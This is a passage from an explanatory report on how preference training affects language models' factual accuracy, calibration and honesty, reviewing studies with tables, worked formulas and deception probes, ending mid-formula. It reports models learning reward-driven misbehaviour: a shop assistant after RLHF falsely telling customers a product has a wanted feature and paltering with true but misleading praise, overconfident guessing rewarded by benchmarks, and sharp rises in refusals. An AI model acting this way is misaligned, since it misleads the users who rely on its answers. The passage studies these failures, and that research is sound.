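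Preference training often makes answers longer, and longer answers contain more claims that could be false. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *FLAME*, using Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. (This Lin is not the first author of TruthfulQA.) They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 answers written by people, then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of the model's own answers. The fine-tuned model scored how well each answer followed the request.

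The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per answer on three sets of requests: biographies, factual requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and a mixed set of knowledge-heavy requests called FAVA. The last column is the net gain in correct claims divided by the net gain in all claims.

| Requests | Change in length | Correct claims, before → after | False claims, before → after | Correct share of the net gain |
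|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +22% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 30% |
| AlpacaEval | +64% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA | +69% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 87% |

The number of false claims rose on all three sets, which supports the view that a judge who rewards detail encourages falsehood. The number of correct claims also rose, but the ratio of correct to false claims added varied widely. On biographies, most of the added claims were false, while on FAVA the model added almost seven correct claims for each false one. Length therefore explains little unless we also know whether the model could add more correct claims.

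Whether accuracy appears to rise or fall can also depend on how it is averaged. On FAVA, FActScore fell from 54.4% to 52.9%, but the share of all claims that were correct rose from 45% to 51%. FActScore weights every answer equally, while pooling the claims gives longer answers more weight.

Someone who reads a whole biography encounters 35 false claims after preference training, up from 27 before, and the extra errors can do harm whatever the average accuracy. Someone looking for one particular fact cares more about whether the answer includes it and gets it right. These models date from 2023 and make far more errors than current ones, but a model can still run out of accurate information about a subject before its answer reaches the length that a judge prefers.

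### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Most of Llama 2 70B's drop in accuracy on biographies came before preference training. When prompted with five sample biographies, the base model made 15.3 correct and 13.5 false claims per answer. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, it made 21.1 correct and 26.8 false claims per answer.

One suspected cause is that human experts write training answers containing facts the model has never learned. Suppose a contractor's answer correctly gives the exact height of one watchtower on the Great Wall. If the model hasn't already learned that height, the example can't teach it to recall the figure. The model may instead learn that a good answer includes a precise height, and invent one for the next watchtower. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found, using short factual questions, that fine-tuning on facts the base model hadn't learned increases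 false answers.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with ordinary assistant training data. They split each example answer into claims and tested whether Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, could already recall each claim when asked in several ways. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on the same prompts, with the same numbers of answers and refusals, and varied only which factual claims the answers kept. Each copy wrote 500 biographies.

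| Factual claims in training that the model already knew | Supported share of claims in its biographies | Supported claims in total | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| Half | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| None | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training only on familiar facts raised the supported share by about 12 percentage points, but it also made the model refuse 43% of the requests, although all three copies were trained on the same number of refusals. The total number of supported claims fell well below that of the half-and-half copy. The copy trained on familiar facts therefore made fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones, much as in the invented example about Chinese history. The experiment covers one base model and one dataset, and the copy trained on unfamiliar facts was trained on slightly shorter answers.

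Becker and colleagues also describe a rival explanation from Kaplan and colleagues (2026), who attribute the errors to new training interfering with facts the model already holds. Both explanations can be true, and either would make a model less accurate before preference training begins. Anyone who compares a base model with a finished assistant and attributes the difference to raters' preferences is therefore likely to include this earlier loss of accuracy by mistake.

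Unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate when they appear in preference training. In a pilot study with the smaller Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer more accurate biographies. The preferred biographies came from a version of the model that could look things up, and 55% of their claims were correct. The rejected ones came from the same model without that ability, and 39% of their claims were correct. After this training, the model wrote biographies from memory, and only 23.5% of its claims were correct. It made 34.9 false claims per biography, up from 22.0 for the base model.

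A careful rater would have made the same choices in most of those pairs. Preference training can therefore lower accuracy even when raters have no bias towards pleasing falsehoods, if the chosen answers contain information the model lacks. When Lin and colleagues took both answers from the unaided model and chose the more accurate one, the correct share rose slightly, to 41.6%. This agrees with the ideal formula for RLHF, in which training only reweights answers the reference model might already give. It also gives developers a reason to have raters compare the model's own answers, even when another system writes better ones.

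### Open models, stage by stage

The cleanest recent evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes versions of its models from after each stage of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and applied fine-tuning on examples, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, applied the same stages in the same order to their own base model. Becker and colleagues later ran factual tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct at each stage.

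In the table below, PopQA consists of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions. For WildHalu, models describe 500 real people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The biography test covers 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

| Model and measure | After example fine-tuning | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
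|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B, PopQA | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Tülu 3 405B, MMLU | 84.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, WildHalu: supported share of claims | 77.9% | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, WildHalu: supported claims | 6,939 | 7,566 | 7,235 |
| OLMo 3 7B, WildHalu: refusals | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B, biographies: supported share of claims | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, biographies: supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
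| OLMo 3 7B, biographies: refusals | 9 | 200 | 229 |

The PopQA scores hardly changed. Over the same preference stage, Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers and the results are adjusted for length, rose from 30% to 50%. So preference training greatly changed how the model answers, but barely changed how many facts it could produce when asked. The MMLU gain may not reflect more knowledge, because the model could reason before answering, and better reasoning or tidier answers would also raise the score.

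OLMo 3's results on WildHalu show a mild form of the FLAME pattern. After preference training, the model made about 630 more supported claims and, going by the published percentages, about 340 more unsupported ones. The share of claims that were supported fell by just over one percentage point, but after the final stage it was higher than before preference training.

The biographies changed far more. Preference training made the model refuse 200 of the 500 requests, up from nine, yet the total number of supported claims rose by nearly 600. Unsupported claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 6,200. Some of the increase in the share of supported claims must come from selection, since a model that refuses requests about people it has little information on is left with easier subjects. But refusals can't add supported claims, so the remaining biographies must also have contained more correct details.

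FActScore exaggerates this improvement. The version that Becker and colleagues used counts refusals as fully supported, and its average rises from 34.7% to 66.3% during preference training. Without refusals, the average rises from about 34% to 44%, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain comes from the scoring rule.

A third set of stage-by-stage figures shows why counting only errors can mislead. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 22,267 trivia questions and counted the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 95%. Over the preference stage, wrong answers at this confidence level rose from 1.2% to 2.8% of all questions, while right answers rose from 13% to 21%. Training with verifiable rewards then raised both figures further.

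The same paper's results conflict on whether overall accuracy rose or fell. In its main comparison of five base models with their finished versions, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. In an appendix breakdown of four of the same pairs on the same two sets of questions, accuracy rose by 9 to 15 points. Huang and colleagues do not explain the contradiction, so neither result deserves much weight.

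Most of this recent evidence relies on AI judgements. In FLAME the model judged its own answers, and much of Tülu 3's published preference data follows UltraFeedback, a method for collecting judgements from AI systems. These experiments show the effects of the training procedure, but they are weaker evidence about training on the judgements of people who have three minutes per pair and miss most of the errors in a confident answer.

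### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. InstructGPT invented content half as often as GPT-3 but twice as often as the intermediate model, which was fine-tuned only on examples, so both sides can cite it. Most of the decline that Li and colleagues reported also happened during fine-tuning on examples, as did most of the fall in accuracy on Llama 2 70B's biographies. Some comparisons that start from the reference model show accuracy rising, and others show it falling.

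The choice of questions matters nearly as much. If a model has learned a fact well, it will usually state it correctly at every stage of training. On obscure subjects, preference training can make it more likely either to guess or to decline to answer. Lin and colleagues' judge favoured full answers, and their model wrote biographies with many errors. Ettinger and colleagues chose preference data that encouraged concise answers, and OLMo 3 declined far more often. Nobody has isolated which feature of the data made the difference, but the contrast is evidence against the idea that preference training must make a model guess.

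Different benchmarks can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. The final OLMo 3.1 Think 32B scores higher than its predecessor, OLMo 2 32B, on MMLU (86% against 77%) but lower on PopQA (31% against 37%). The two models differ in their pretraining, so neither result is evidence about the effect of preference training.

The evidence that preference training reduces a model's knowledge is weak. Tülu 3's factual recall stayed level, and mixing pretraining text into training largely reversed InstructGPT's losses in reading comprehension. There is better evidence that preference training makes models produce more false statements, but only when the judge rewards detail, the subject is obscure, or the preferred answers go beyond the model's knowledge.

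Outsiders can rarely test either claim on the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, because they have no access to the intermediate versions. Open weights don't guarantee that access either. Becker and colleagues used OLMo 3 for their comparison because Alibaba had not released the intermediate versions of Qwen 3 Instruct. If a developer uses preference rewards and verifiable rewards together, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super, it may have no saved version trained on one without the other. To isolate the effect of the preference reward, the developer would have to train a second copy without it.

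## Checking whether expressed confidence still matches accuracy

A developer can use accuracy figures to see how many of a model's answers are right, but someone reading a single answer needs to know how much to trust it. A model that is right 70% of the time can still be very useful if it sounds sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. DeVilling's main complaint is that preference training makes every answer sound equally sure.

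Researchers measure two kinds of confidence, and results for one often don't carry over to the other. The first, token confidence, is the probability that the model assigns to the token that gives its answer. If the model gives "B" a probability of 80% on a multiple-choice question, its token confidence in B is 80%. Chatbot users normally don't see this number. The second is the confidence that the model puts into words, such as "I'm 80% sure" or "probably".

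### Computing a calibration error

The usual measure for both is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Here are 100 invented answers from one model.

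| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The error is 1.0 + 4.5 + 7.5, or 13 percentage points, all of it from overconfidence.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) points out that a model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model claimed 68% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, because 68 of the 100 are right, but readers would not know which 32 to doubt. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the table, AUROC is 65%, counting ties as half, while assigning confidence at random would give about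 50%.

### GPT-4's token probabilities

The best-known evidence that training damages calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and compared its token probabilities for A, B, C and D with how often each option was right. The probabilities matched accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterward. OpenAI also credits RLHF with large gains on TruthfulQA, so post-training seems to have made GPT-4 better at avoiding common misconceptions while making its probabilities less reliable.

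The calibration graphs are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they look. Someone who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon wants the model's best answer every time, and preference training pushes the model towards giving that answer consistently. In the earlier example, strong optimisation raised the probability of answering "no" from 60% to 95%. That model would look overconfident on a calibration graph even if it had never told anyone it was certain.

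If training only makes a model's probabilities too extreme, rescaling them should restore calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a model trained with RLHF at Anthropic by adjusting its temperature, a number T that divides the log-odds between answers. With T = 2.5, a probability of 95% in a choice between two answers becomes 76%. The same value of T largely repaired calibration on several unrelated tests.

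The ideal formula for RLHF shows when such a repair can work. For two answers to the same question,

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + β × reward gap

If raters prefer an answer more strongly the more probability the reference model gave it, so that the reward gap is always the same multiple of the original log-odds, training multiplies all the log-odds by one factor. Setting the temperature to that factor divides it back out and restores them. But if raters prefer the less likely answer strongly enough to make it the more likely one, no temperature can restore the original order. When 70 of 100 raters wrongly chose "yes" in the earlier example, "no" ended up at 11%. Raising the temperature brings it closer to 50% but never above it.

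Kadavath and colleagues call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair. Later work suggests that a single temperature is often too crude an adjustment. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that the shift after RLHF varies, so they predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, improved the calibration of two open models trained with direct preference optimisation by changing the temperature, and improved it further with extra fine-tuning.

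### Confidence in words

Users read a model's words, not its token probabilities, so a model with distorted token probabilities might still serve them well. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two early Claude models to state how likely their answers were to be right. The stated probabilities were generally better calibrated than the token probabilities, and for ChatGPT and GPT-4 this held even after temperature scaling. The results for Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model, were less consistent. At least some models, then, retained information about their uncertainty after RLHF and could state it when asked.

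Newer measurements are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The table averages the results.

| Measure | Base models | Chat versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 73% |
| Calibration error, token probabilities | 6 points | 22 points |
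| Calibration error, stated percentages | 39 points | 61 points |
| Calibration error, phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 34 points | 50 points |

For the token probabilities, post-training itself accounts for about 13 of the 16 added points, and the chat format for the rest.

The large errors for stated confidence don't directly contradict the earlier result, because the two tests measured different things. Tian and colleagues measured confidence in the answers a model gave. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how likely that option was to be right, although only one of the four is ever right. A model that claimed 86% confidence in every option would have an error of 61 points, the same as the chat versions' average. This test may therefore partly measure a model's readiness to endorse any answer it is shown.

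Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. When the researchers placed the same answer in the model's turn instead of the user's, stated confidence rose by an average of 18 percentage points, or 27 when the model chose from the phrases. If deference to users were the only problem, confidence should have been higher when the answer was in the user's turn.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC after post-training, across three confidence measures and several model sizes. Qwen3 was among the families that got worse in the 2026 study, so whether calibration appears to improve or worsen can probably depend on how researchers elicit confidence.

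*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures a model's confidence by the meaning of its answers instead of their exact words. If a model answers a question 100 times and 80 of its answers mean "Beijing", its confidence in Beijing is 80%. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-training could break this calibration, but so could asking for step-by-step reasoning, which involves no human raters.

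Some newer commercial models also state confidence that doesn't match their accuracy. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had models label texts and state their confidence. When they judged how emotionally intense a text was, the calibration error was 67 points for GPT-5-mini and 53 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to 37 and 31 points, and methods that can shift confidence up or down freely reduced both to under four. Without versions from before preference training to compare with, we can't tell where the overconfidence came from.

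### Reward models that prefer high numbers

These comparisons between base and finished models can't isolate the effect of preference training, because post-training includes much more than that. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to isolating it by comparing models just before and just after the preference stage. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training but bunched near the top afterwards.

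To find out why, they took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and attached random confidence scores. When they gave a reward model two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other 0 to 3, it consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the benchmark marked the answer as good or bad. The bias also appeared in a model trained with direct preference optimisation.

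Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely contains requests for a confidence score, so raters' liking for high scores probably isn't why the reward model favors them. The reward model has to extrapolate from other examples. It may have learned that confident prose tends to win, or it may treat "9 out of 10" as a good grade for the answer. Either way, reinforcement learning would reward the language model for stating high confidence.

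The effect on calibration was smaller than this bias suggests. Leng and colleagues' results are mixed, although they write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. Calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B, while for Mistral-7B it rose in most, though usually by less than two points.

Even the improvements in calibration are of limited use. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points, but only because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Its AUROC was 51% before and 52% after, so its stated confidence remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

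### Raters who dislike hedges

Users rarely ask for a numerical confidence estimate, so the ordinary wording of answers matters more. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Without special instructions, the models rarely indicated how sure they were. When prompted in various ways to do so, they expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. Answers that expressed certainty were right more often than those that expressed doubt (53% against 32%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

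Readers also tend to take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on "I'm certain it's..." nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is..." about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that stops hedging therefore sounds certain to most readers, even if it never says it is.

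Overconfidence also had lasting effects. Participants played a 50-round game and learned after each decision whether it was right. Some of them saw five confidently worded wrong answers from the AI during the first 20 questions. They made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, when the AI's wording was reliable again. Participants who had seen five right answers worded doubtfully recovered to 98%.

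Zhou and colleagues trace the missing hedges to preference training. The base and example-tuned models they examined used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF versions used more expressions of certainty. A public reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening should be preferred to a doubtful one 99.7% of the time. But the researchers scored only fragments such as "I think it's", without the answer that would follow, and a reward model may score complete answers differently.

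The bias in the preference data behind that reward model is much milder. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected answers and 4.5% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, and text with neither did best. The raters seem to have disliked hedging without especially liking expressions of certainty.

Some of that dislike may be deserved. If hedged answers are wrong more often, as they were in the MMLU test, then raters who care only about accuracy will reject them more often. Zhou and colleagues did not separate dislike of hedging from dislike of errors. Hosking and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of unfairness, because crowdworkers marked more errors in cautious answers even though those answers contained fewer. A reward model trained on such judgements could easily learn to penalise expressions of doubt in themselves.

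### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, putting much less of the blame on raters. They argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that the way developers grade models then encourages guessing.

The first part of the argument is that a model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will sometimes write invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, a base model's error rate is at least twice its misclassification rate on a test made up of half valid statements and half random errors. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't recognise it.

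For facts like birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many do not appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but a base model has to imitate its training text, in which people mostly state birthdays rather than admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider these errors inevitable only for base models.

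Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the second part of the argument is that it often doesn't because most popular benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten the paper examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the average for guessing falls to 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. When a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c).

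| Chance of being right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Guessing pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose printing the penalty in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

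One recent result fits their account well. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge benchmark, but that when it didn't know an answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. It would still rank first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

But benchmarks don't train models, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the same research, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Their influence would have to be indirect, with developers choosing the models and training methods that score best. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards acts more directly, since a reward of one for a right answer and zero for anything else creates the same incentive to guess. In a talk about the research, co-author Santosh Vempala similarly argues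 that post-training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

Raters can create this incentive too. Suppose a rater compares a guess with "I don't know" and always prefers the guess if it is right. If it is wrong, only a share d of raters notice and prefer the admission of ignorance. With a chance p that the guess is right,

share of votes for the guess = p + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

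In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers marked only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers. Suppose raters notice 20% of wrong guesses and otherwise prefer a guess to an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then win 86% of the votes. Abstaining would win a majority only if raters noticed more than 71% of wrong guesses. Raters who miss most errors therefore reward guessing, much as a benchmark does when it has no penalty for wrong answers.

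The two explanations differ more in how well they account for missing hedges. Raters' dislike of hedges can explain why a model leaves out "probably". Right-or-wrong grading can explain why the model guesses, but not why it drops the hedge, because a program that checks only the final answer gives "probably Nanjing" and "Nanjing" the same score. Either explanation could be true even if preference training hasn't damaged what the model knows.

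### Schulman's case for reinforcement learning

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that reinforcement learning could be part of the solution. According to The Decoder, he started from a weakness of training models to imitate example answers. A model learns to make facts up if the answers contain facts unfamiliar to it, as later fine-tuning experiments also found. Training it to imitate "I don't know" on questions it could have answered can also teach it not to answer questions it could answer correctly.

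Contractors can't easily avoid either mistake, since they don't know which facts the model has learned. Their examples can teach it how to express doubt, but not when to do so. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for each. If a confident error scores lower than "I don't know," the model can learn to use its internal signs of uncertainty to decide when to abstain.

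Schulman acknowledged that the reward models of the time didn't meet that demanding condition. They learned which of two answers people preferred, not how much better it was. Raters might all rank a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, but that ranking is consistent with penalizing a wrong answer by 0.1 points or by nine. A model should guess whenever it is more than 9% sure under the smaller penalty, but only when it is more than 90% sure under the larger one. Schulman also conceded that raters often lack the information to check a claim, so RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

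The InstructGPT results on TruthfulQA give the argument some support. When models were told to answer only if certain, reinforcement learning alone produced fewer false answers than fine-tuning on examples. False answers became much more common when OpenAI mixed in pretraining text, which again trained the model to imitate text.

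## Finding out whether a model says things it does not believe

Accuracy tests can't distinguish an honest mistake from a falsehood that a model tells because people prefer it to the right answer. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this, because it can misreport its confidence too. Researchers need to estimate what the model believes independently of what it claims. They can then check whether preference training makes its claims differ more from its beliefs.

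### Estimating what a model believes

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting AI deception, defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that a model asserts while believing, given the conversation so far, that it is false. The definition excludes true but misleading statements and doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Telling FIBS* concedes that it is hard in general to establish whether a model believes something. It is easier when the context supplies the evidence. If a product sheet in the conversation lists a phone as lacking 5G, and the model tells a customer that the phone has 5G, the transcript is enough to identify the falsehood. A conversation about the Great Wall usually contains no such evidence, so researchers have to infer what the model believes.

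One simple method is to ask the model a neutral yes-or-no question about the wall and read off the probability it gives to "yes". If that is 10%, researchers take 10% as the model's degree of belief in the myth.

Preference training also affects the model's answer to the neutral question. If raters prefer the myth, training can make "yes" more likely there as well as in ordinary conversation. The estimated belief then matches the claim, so the test classifies the claim as an honest mistake even if the right answer is still encoded elsewhere in the model.

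A single answer may also rest on little more than a memorised phrase. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) therefore checks whether a model also gets neighbouring facts right. For the Great Wall, these might include its width and the distance to the Moon. Suppose that a model with connected knowledge answers each neighbouring question correctly 90% of the time, while a model that has memorised only the main answer does so 50% of the time. If the questions are independent, three correct answers multiply the odds in favour of connected knowledge by (0.9 / 0.5)³, or about 5.8. (These figures are invented.)

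Researchers can also ask the model about its belief and its commitment separately. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs models to give a false answer in the most certain language they can justify. It then asks how defensible the answer is and, separately, how likely it is to be true. This keeps researchers from mistaking a persuasive tone for belief, although the model's reply about likelihood is still text it has learned to write.

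Probes avoid relying on the model's words. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as its activations. Researchers record these for many statements they know to be true or false, and then calculate

truth direction = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

To score a new statement, they multiply its activations by the matching numbers in the truth direction, add the results and use the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability that it is true. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but suppose a model had only two. If true statements average (1, 0.2) and false ones average (−1, 0.2), the truth direction is their difference, (2, 0). A new statement with activations (0.8, −3) scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 × (−3) = 1.6, which the logistic function converts to 83%. The second activation has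 no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements.

A probe may still measure something other than what the model believes. On uncontroversial facts, what is true and what most people accept as true are the same, so a probe built from such facts could be tracking either. Popular myths would distinguish the two, but a typical set of simple statements about cities or chemical elements contains few of them. A probe can also find information that the model never uses when it answers.

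Some researchers therefore compare probes with behaviour. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to play 15 personas, and checks whether, when challenged, they defend statements more strongly if those statements have higher probe scores. A plausible statement might get both a higher score and a stronger defence, whatever the persona believes, so the paper repeats the analysis using how much training changed each score.

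### A shop assistant that knows the product is wrong

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which borrows Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth, reports the most direct test of whether preference training makes a model's claims diverge from its beliefs. In a simulated online shop, an AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The assistant has a table of eight features for each product, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for one particular feature.

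Liang and colleagues varied a single entry in the product table, listing the feature that the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. They made all three versions of 1,200 scenarios, 3,600 in total, and had another language model classify what the assistant claimed about the feature. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Claims the feature is present | Expresses uncertainty | Claims the feature is absent |
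|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the assistant usually reported what its table contained. After it, the assistant told most customers that the product had the feature they wanted, whatever the table listed. The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way, with false claims rising from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent.

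After training, a "yes" became much less reliable for the customer. The three versions were equally common, so about 73% of Llama-3-8B's positive claims were correct before training and only 39% afterwards. Its denials remained about as reliable as before (75% correct, then 79%), but it made far fewer of them. Liang and colleagues measured the overall association between the table and the claims with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, so the claims still depended on the facts to some extent.

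One possible explanation is that training made the assistant worse at reading its table. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature and used the probability of its answer as a measure of its belief. Training had increased positive claims most where this belief was low. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

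The evidence for this reading is strongest when the feature was absent. The assistant's instructions contained the correct answer, so the case that it knowingly said something false doesn't depend entirely on answer probabilities. Some of the false claims were probably still mistakes, since even before training the model correctly denied an absent feature only 62% of the time. But carelessness alone would be unlikely to push the errors so consistently towards the answer customers wanted.

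The larger figure, 84.5%, is weaker evidence that the model says things it does not believe. When the table left the feature unspecified, the model had no grounds for a positive claim, but no reason to think it false either. The belief question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model couldn't answer that it didn't know. These claims suggest indifference to the truth more than lying.

### What the shop rewarded

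The models came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained them without human raters. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the assistant, chose a product and compared two versions of the service before learning whether the product met the requirement. The project collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training, so the reward was a simulated customer's immediate satisfaction.

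This customer could not see the feature table, so d, the share of raters in the earlier calculation who notice that an answer is false, was close to zero by design. The customer also had a clear reason to like good news, since it wanted a cheap product with the right feature. Under those conditions, we should expect training to reward false reassurance. The experiment confirms that small models learn it readily, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happens when raters can check sources and are instructed to value truth. The setup is closer to a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, like those behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

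Satisfaction was also a poor guide to what customers gained. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the average score for purchases fell below zero. By then, the simulated customers would have been better off buying nothing. (When the judge gave its ratings after seeing the outcome, the purchases improved instead.)

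*Machine Bullshit* also examines paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which a search for false statements would miss. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the table did not list the cheapest model's filter type. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had the filter and said which was cheaper. After training, it recommended the cheapest model in the table as one that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and bagless design, but never mentioned that it had no information about the filter.

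According to an AI judge, paltering in the shop rose by 57.8% after training. The rise was much smaller in settings the training had not covered, at 7.9% on a new set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and 4.1% on political questions. Paltering in the shop also did more damage after training. With the other kinds of misleading language held fixed, it was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the value of the customer's purchase, compared with 0.49 before training.

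These labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims. When ten people judged each of 30 examples, they barely agreed on which ones contained paltering (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11). The AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70% of the time. In the easy cases, where at least eight of the ten people agreed, it always matched.

### Calculating the Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues summarise the link between belief and claim in a single number. For each statement, p is the model's belief that it is true, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. Then

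Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y:

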